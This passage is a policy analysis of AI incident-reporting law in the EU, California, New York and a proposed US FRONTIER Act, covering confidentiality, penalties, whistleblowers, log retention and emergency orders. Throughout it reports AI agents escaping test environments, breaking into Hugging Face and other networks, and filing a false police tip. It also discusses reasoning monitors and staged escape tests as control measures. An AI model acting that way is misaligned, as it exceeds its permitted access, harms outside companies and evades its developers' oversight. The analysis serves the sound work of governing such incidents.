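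Officials could keep the company from being identified by reporting only "one loss-of-control incident", but nobody could learn anything useful from that. Combining several years of reports would help with both problems, though the lessons would be old by the time they appeared.

For serious incidents, it would be better to name the developer and withhold the dangerous details. The developer's name is of little use to an attacker once the weakness is fixed, but customers and possible victims could use it to check their own records. The main objection is that companies will be less candid if they expect to be named. This objection is stronger for near misses, which nobody outside the company has a claim to know about, than for actual break-ins.

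### Sharing among developers

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets its six members exchange sensitive information without publishing it. The Forum has set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may discuss. Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving evaluations, safeguards and monitoring, or fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

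These limits probably make members more willing to share, but none of the listed uses clearly covers warning an outside software maker or a victim. Neither Hugging Face nor xAI is a member, although xAI is a known frontier developer. The Forum says it is working to include more companies. It also acknowledges that information can generally fail to reach the people who need it when nobody is clearly responsible for receiving it.

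A public authority could fill some of this gap. Under the FRONTIER Act, every large developer would have to register three points of contact, so the Under Secretary could warn every developer within an hour of reading a report, though the bill doesn't require this. A confidential warning could contain far more technical detail than a public summary, and it wouldn't need to name the company that had the incident.

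### Exchange between the EU and the US

Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators in other countries, if they have first agreed on arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena urge the US to use this provision, because the AI Office will receive information that matters to American public safety. The Hugging Face breach supports their argument. OpenAI, a Californian company, notified the EU about an attack on another American company but is not known to have notified California.

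The exchange could be one-sided, because SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include foreign governments and the FRONTIER Act has no provision for sharing incident reports with them. The EU would also need a suitable partner, since Article 78(5) refers to regulatory authorities and the US has no federal regulator for frontier models. The Under Secretary would be an obvious choice if the FRONTIER Act passed. In the meantime, national cyber agencies can use their existing contacts to exchange details of software flaws, which are often the most urgent part of a report.

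Other countries are no further ahead. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and cross-border exchange of risk information was among the most evident gaps. Public sources could easily omit confidential arrangements between governments, so the true position may be somewhat better.

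### Secrecy and the results of publicity in 2026

Companies fear that a published report will help people sue them. Confidential filing only partly reduces that risk. An exemption from public-records law blocks requests to the government for the report, but it doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy during a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer will therefore edit the report as if a plaintiff might read it, even if the agency promises confidentiality. Companies need a safe harbour for stronger protection, and legislators could grant one without keeping the incident secret.

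Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding parts of a report. An account of an escape may reveal how a company trains its models or builds its test environments, which competitors would like to know. But the fact that a model broke into another company, the date and the victim's identity are not trade secrets. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows that a report can leave out confidential information and still be informative, since it corrected OpenAI's first explanation even though OpenAI could remove non-public information.

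Herbosch and Hannes Bastians suggest that OpenAI's notice to European regulators was perhaps more important than its public statement. Telling a regulator is certainly more useful for containing an attack, but publicity has so far done more to help people learn from this one. Arnold and Llerena describe how academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its rivals examined the published facts within days and asked questions that helped everyone understand the breach better. Developers also found similar incidents of their own once they knew what to look for.

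Publicity also changed policy. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported in September that the governor had acted in response to alarm over such incidents, reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. The resulting recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), include wider incident reporting and cite dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. According to the Carnegie guide by Ziosi et al., SB 53 was meant to generate this kind of evidence for future policy. In 2026, however, legislators got most of their evidence from public accounts.

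Relying on companies to volunteer those accounts is unfair to the ones that do because, as Arnold and Llerena note, a company that describes its failures faces more scrutiny than one that says little. Requiring every developer to publish a short notice within a fixed time after a serious break-in would remove much of the advantage of staying quiet.

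## Enforcement, investigation and the division of power between governments

A company that discloses its failures attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet, so a reporting duty needs penalties that make silence the worse choice. California's maximum fine for one missing report is $1 million, while the EU's can exceed $1 billion for a large developer. No fine under any of these laws is on public record yet.

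### Penalties for failing to report

California's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. When New York's law takes effect in January 2027, it will cap penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also penalises only large developers and leaves lawsuits to its attorney general. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, and both the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek them.

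Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The limit is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission considers how long a breach lasted when it sets the amount, but a longer breach does not raise the limit. It can also fine a provider for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer, so hiding an incident becomes riskier once the AI Office requests information.

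To compare these limits, suppose a leading developer earned $50 billion last year and reports one incident 30 days late. It has no earlier violations, and the authority treats the late report as a single violation.

| Law or bill | Calculation | Largest penalty | Share of annual revenue | Time the developer takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 × $1 million | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
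| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 1 × $1 million | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 30 × $1 million | $30 million | 0.06% | 5 hours |
| EU AI Act | 3% × $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |

California's attorney general could argue that each day without a report was a new violation, which would raise the state's maximum penalty to $30 million. But SB 53 sets no daily rate, and a court would probably hesitate to multiply the penalty by 30 without clearer wording. The total could also rise if the developer had made false statements about the risk or ignored its own framework, since those are separate violations, but the maximum for three violations would still be $3 million.

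Whether such penalties deter concealment depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose the developer expects to lose a $20 million contract if it discloses, and sees a 10% chance that anyone will find out if it doesn't. The expected penalty for 30 days of silence is $100,000 in California, $3 million under the federal bill and $150 million in the EU. Only the EU figure exceeds the contract's value, and it is based on the maximum fine. If the Commission imposed a tenth of that, the expected penalty would be $15 million, less than the contract is worth. The federal bill's daily rate deters long concealment better. After a year, the maximum penalty would be $365 million and the expected penalty would be $36.5 million.

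Small developers face the opposite pattern. A laboratory with $5 million in annual revenue risks no penalty in California for concealing an incident, but in the EU the maximum fine of €15 million is about three times that revenue. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to impose the maximum.

Authorities have done little enforcement so far. California decided that the Hugging Face breach was not reportable, so it had no grounds to punish anyone for failing to report it. The EU has gone further. In October it requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it may open formal investigations. But the Commission had no power to fine when the breach happened, and a company would certainly contest a fine for its conduct in July. A misleading answer to the October requests would be easier to punish.

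### How an unreported incident comes to light

SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The events of 2026 largely support this expectation. According to GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had breached and the AI firms themselves. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) adds that firms often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after outside researchers had found them.

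Whistleblowers are the best check on deliberate concealment, because an employee may know about the incident, the developer's role in it and the decision not to report it. Victims see the intrusion but may not know whose model was involved. Researchers depend on public traces, such as the activity they found on RubyGems, and auditors visit on a schedule.

The Institute for Law & AI explains that California protects whistleblowers on two grounds. Any employee may tell the authorities about a suspected violation of law, including a failure to report a critical safety incident. An employee who is "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of such incidents may also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. In both cases, the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what they report.

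Suppose an engineer on a product team learns that an agent entered another company's network and that managers decided not to report it. Nobody was hurt. California has said that the Hugging Face breach fell outside its reporting duty, so the engineer would struggle to show reasonable cause to believe that the failure to report was illegal. The engineer could report a catastrophic danger instead, but might not count as responsible for managing incident risk. The engineer would also need to argue that the danger involved more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The narrow reporting trigger therefore also weakens whistleblower protection.

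Contractors have even less protection. The Institute for Law & AI points out that developers often use them for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and safety evaluations, yet California's rules generally cover only employees. Outside evaluation companies also get no protection from retaliation. New York's existing whistleblower law is broader because it covers contractors and disclosures about substantial dangers that break no law.

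SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for employees who manage incident risk. The company must send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern and report such concerns to its directors every quarter. In May 2026, a channel like this could have taken OpenAI's early warning beyond the team that first handled it. But an employee who uses the channel in good faith without reasonable cause may not be protected against retaliation if the employer identifies them.

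The state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which the developer in the table earns in about six seconds. A lawsuit by the employee is a greater threat to the company, because a court can award damages and order it to stop the retaliation. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the company's action against them, the company has to prove that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

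The attorney general must write an anonymised annual report on these disclosures, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. If the report showed several tips about unreported incidents in a year when developers filed almost no reports, legislators would have some evidence of concealment. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, and people can send the AI Office anonymous tips. The directive protects contractors and, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, family members, who may work in the same industry.

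### Who can demand records and logs

The Commission has the widest powers of investigation. It can demand documents and information from a provider, evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and require access to the model through its API or source code. These powers are suited to checking what a model can do or whether its provider followed the law. Reconstructing an escape also requires records of what the agents did, and the Commission can obtain those only if the company has kept them.

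SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand the logs behind an incident report. The attorney general can subpoena records when investigating a suspected violation. But according to the Institute for Law & AI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and the emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Both could therefore have little power to respond to an incident that falls just outside the reporting duty.

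Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers could see a very large developer's unredacted records at any time. This would help with an investigation, but smaller developers would have no verifier. According to the sponsors' summary, the Under Secretary would make rules, issue licences and oversee verifiers, but the summary lists no general power to demand a developer's records after an incident.

None of the laws specifies which agent logs a developer must keep. The EU requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but has no such rule for general-purpose models. The Code of Practice requires signatories to keep incident documentation for five years. That duty helps only after the company has recognised an incident, and by then it may have deleted the earliest logs.

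The incidents of 2026 suggest how long companies should be required to keep logs. OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face breach about eight weeks after it first saw agents on the internet. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false police tip, and it disclosed the visa applications in October, five months after the first of them. A company that deleted logs after 30 days would have lost the earliest evidence in all three cases. Six months would have been just enough for the visa applications, so a one-year minimum would be safer.

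In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) included record-keeping in their voluntary practices for testing advanced agents. Hoefer reports that developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve evidence and reconstruct what the agents did. They should then find the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen controls before restarting the system. These practices are a more useful guide to investigation than anything in the state laws, although companies can ignore them without penalty.

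### Independent investigation and tracked fixes

GovAI wants much of this to be compulsory, including preserving data, tracking fixes and independently investigating sufficiently serious incidents. No US state requires an outside investigation, and GovAI points out that the EU doesn't either.

METR's work on the Hugging Face breach did not cover the earlier incidents during training. A legal duty would have allowed an investigator with legal powers to start with those incidents, summon the on-call staff as witnesses and decide for itself when it had enough evidence.

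An older proposal from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an investigative safety board that would analyse the root causes of significant AI incidents and report its findings to developers, policymakers and the public. Like the National Transportation Safety Board in aviation, such a body could explain failures without imposing penalties. Engineers would probably be more candid with it than with an attorney general, provided the law kept their statements out of enforcement cases.

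Deciding which incidents are "sufficiently serious" is difficult. Under California's definition, the board would have had nothing to investigate in 2026. A better test would be whether an agent had entered an outside system without permission and stayed there undetected, or whether an incident had exposed a weakness that other developers probably shared. The board could choose a few qualifying cases a year, since its investigators would come from the same small pool as auditors.

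Reliable ways to trace agents to their developers would help regulators as well as victims. If a breached company sent an agent's identifying details to the authority, officials could identify the developer and check whether it had filed a report. At present, they may not know which developer to ask.

Tracking fixes matters because explaining an incident does not by itself prevent another. For example, a plan to extend OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning to every cyber test would need a deadline, a named person in charge and a check, such as a staged escape to see whether staff get an alert. A developer could make such a plan enforceable under SB 53 by including it in its framework, but the law does not require a plan after an incident.

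### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This is where a report could lead to a restriction. Suppose a developer tells the Under Secretary that an internal model has taken over part of an electricity network and that copies are still running. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the process would run as follows:

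1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to wait.
2. The provisional order expires after 45 days.
3. The Secretary can issue a final order only with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It lasts 90 days, and renewal requires a fresh finding.
4. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its conditions or the risk has passed.

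Each order would have to state its basis, the restrictions and the conditions for ending it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal district court in Washington. Congress would receive every order and, twice a year, a report on the power's use. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

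These safeguards are substantial, and the time limits would stop an emergency measure from becoming a permanent ban by default. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers some protection against improvised orders from other agencies, but an agency that saw the danger first would have to persuade the Secretary to act.

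The required finding would exclude many serious incidents. By the time OpenAI recognised its own models in the Hugging Face breach, their activity there had ended, so the Secretary would have had to show that restarting the tests threatened mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI voluntarily paused some training for two weeks, but an official who thought the pause too short might have had no power under the bill to extend it.

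The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market, with no 90-day limit. Those measures mainly concern models on the market. The American bill expressly covers development and internal use, so it would be more useful for an unreleased model that keeps escaping from tests in California.

Emergency orders could also discourage reporting. If the developer with $50 billion in revenue earned 40% of it from one model, a 45-day suspension would cost about $2.5 billion, over 80 times the maximum penalty for failing to report for 30 days. The chance to fix a problem before an order takes effect makes reporting less risky, and few reports would involve an imminent catastrophe. Still, Congress could discourage concealment by setting a much higher penalty for hiding an incident that would have justified an order.

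### Federal standards and state laws

SB 53 already lets California accept an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of its own. The federal standard must be meant to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to use it must declare its intent to the Office of Emergency Services, and the office must withdraw its approval if the standard no longer qualifies.

If Congress later weakened the federal duty, California's own duty would therefore apply again. In the meantime, the state could still penalize failures to report, but if it no longer received the reports, its attorney general would have to learn of violations from someone else.

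The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The sponsors named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States would have kept their general laws, protections for minors, rules for businesses that use AI, and control over their own purchasing.

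Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors wanted one set of rules instead of a patchwork of state regulations, and that Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road". The case for uniform rules is stronger for audits than for incident reports. Two states could require incompatible audits of the same framework, whereas a company can usually satisfy several reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest one. Filing California's four-item form also takes much less work than investigating the incident.

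The federal government is also better placed to act on a report about a national network or a foreign thief. The July text's incident-reporting rules were arguably better than those in the state laws it would have replaced, because they had a wider trigger. State attorneys general could still have enforced the text.

Opponents of pre-emption worry that a federal rule could prove too weak. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect at least as much as it pre-empts. Both were criticising the June draft, which would have pre-empted state rules on AI development more generally, but only for three years.

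Their objection applies well to incident reporting, because nobody knows yet which trigger works best. If a small model caused serious attacks in 2028, the July text would have stopped California from extending its reporting duty to that model, and the Under Secretary could not have lowered the federal threshold. Ziosi and her coauthors at Carnegie see California's experience as evidence that can inform federal policy, which is a reason not to end the state's experiment in its first years.

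The November revision's exception for stronger state laws seems the better compromise, but "stronger" can be hard to judge. A state might require reports within 24 hours but only when someone is injured, while the federal rule allowed 72 hours and required no injury. The state law would then be stronger on timing but weaker on coverage. Unless Congress specifies how to compare the two, companies will probably follow both until a court decides.

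### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

The Trump administration has asked for incident reports without waiting for Congress. In late September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as self-regulation. A task force, the Super Intelligence Force, followed in October, but it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

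After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force took its first action, telling developers to disclose such incidents immediately and remedy any harm. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force also said it would not tolerate "delayed notification". It cannot impose fines itself, but it could put pressure on companies through publicity or federal contracts.

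Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, so the task force has until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It also assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a reporting process. According to Stan, this process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

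The NIST, NSA and CISA practices came out the next day and cover control incidents and near misses, a narrower set of events. Hoefer explains that an outsider steering an agent with hidden instructions does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. A developer may not know at first whether its agent acted alone, so it could be unsure which federal channel to use. A single address for both channels would avoid this.

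By 12 November, Michael was describing progress on national standards for developers' reports, according to Constantin. The task force also discussed legal protection for infrastructure companies that report attacks. It later recommended at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility, which appears from Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) to be mainly for companies hit by AI-driven attacks. This would do less for a developer whose own model carried out the attack.

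A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have extended it through fiscal 2035, but that draft did not advance. If the law lapses, companies' lawyers will have another reason to advise against voluntary sharing.

On 3 December, the accord's signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls should keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", a phrase that fits the Hugging Face breach well. But none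 of these deadlines concerns incident reports, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

| Source of the duty | Legally binding in December 2026? | Consequence of staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Commission fine |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Civil penalty, for large developers only |
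| New York and Illinois laws | From 1 January 2027 | Civil penalties, for large developers only |
| FRONTIER Act | No: a bill | None unless Congress passes it |
| White House accord and task force demand | No | Political pressure |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | No | None |

The accord could eventually lead to firmer rules. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The US securities industry has one, but federal law requires most brokers to join it and a federal agency supervises it. Without a statute, an AI equivalent could expel a member for hiding an incident, but the expelled company could keep operating as before.

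State law is a quicker way to make some of these promises binding. If a large developer states in its SB 53 framework that it will report control incidents to the federal agencies, California can penalise it for breaking that promise. The state could also consider designating the federal practices, since SB 53 allows it to accept guidance documents. Those practices would first need reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to California's, and an invitation to share information is probably not enough. A version with a clear trigger and deadline might qualify, and any developer that chose to follow it would then have a legal duty to do so.
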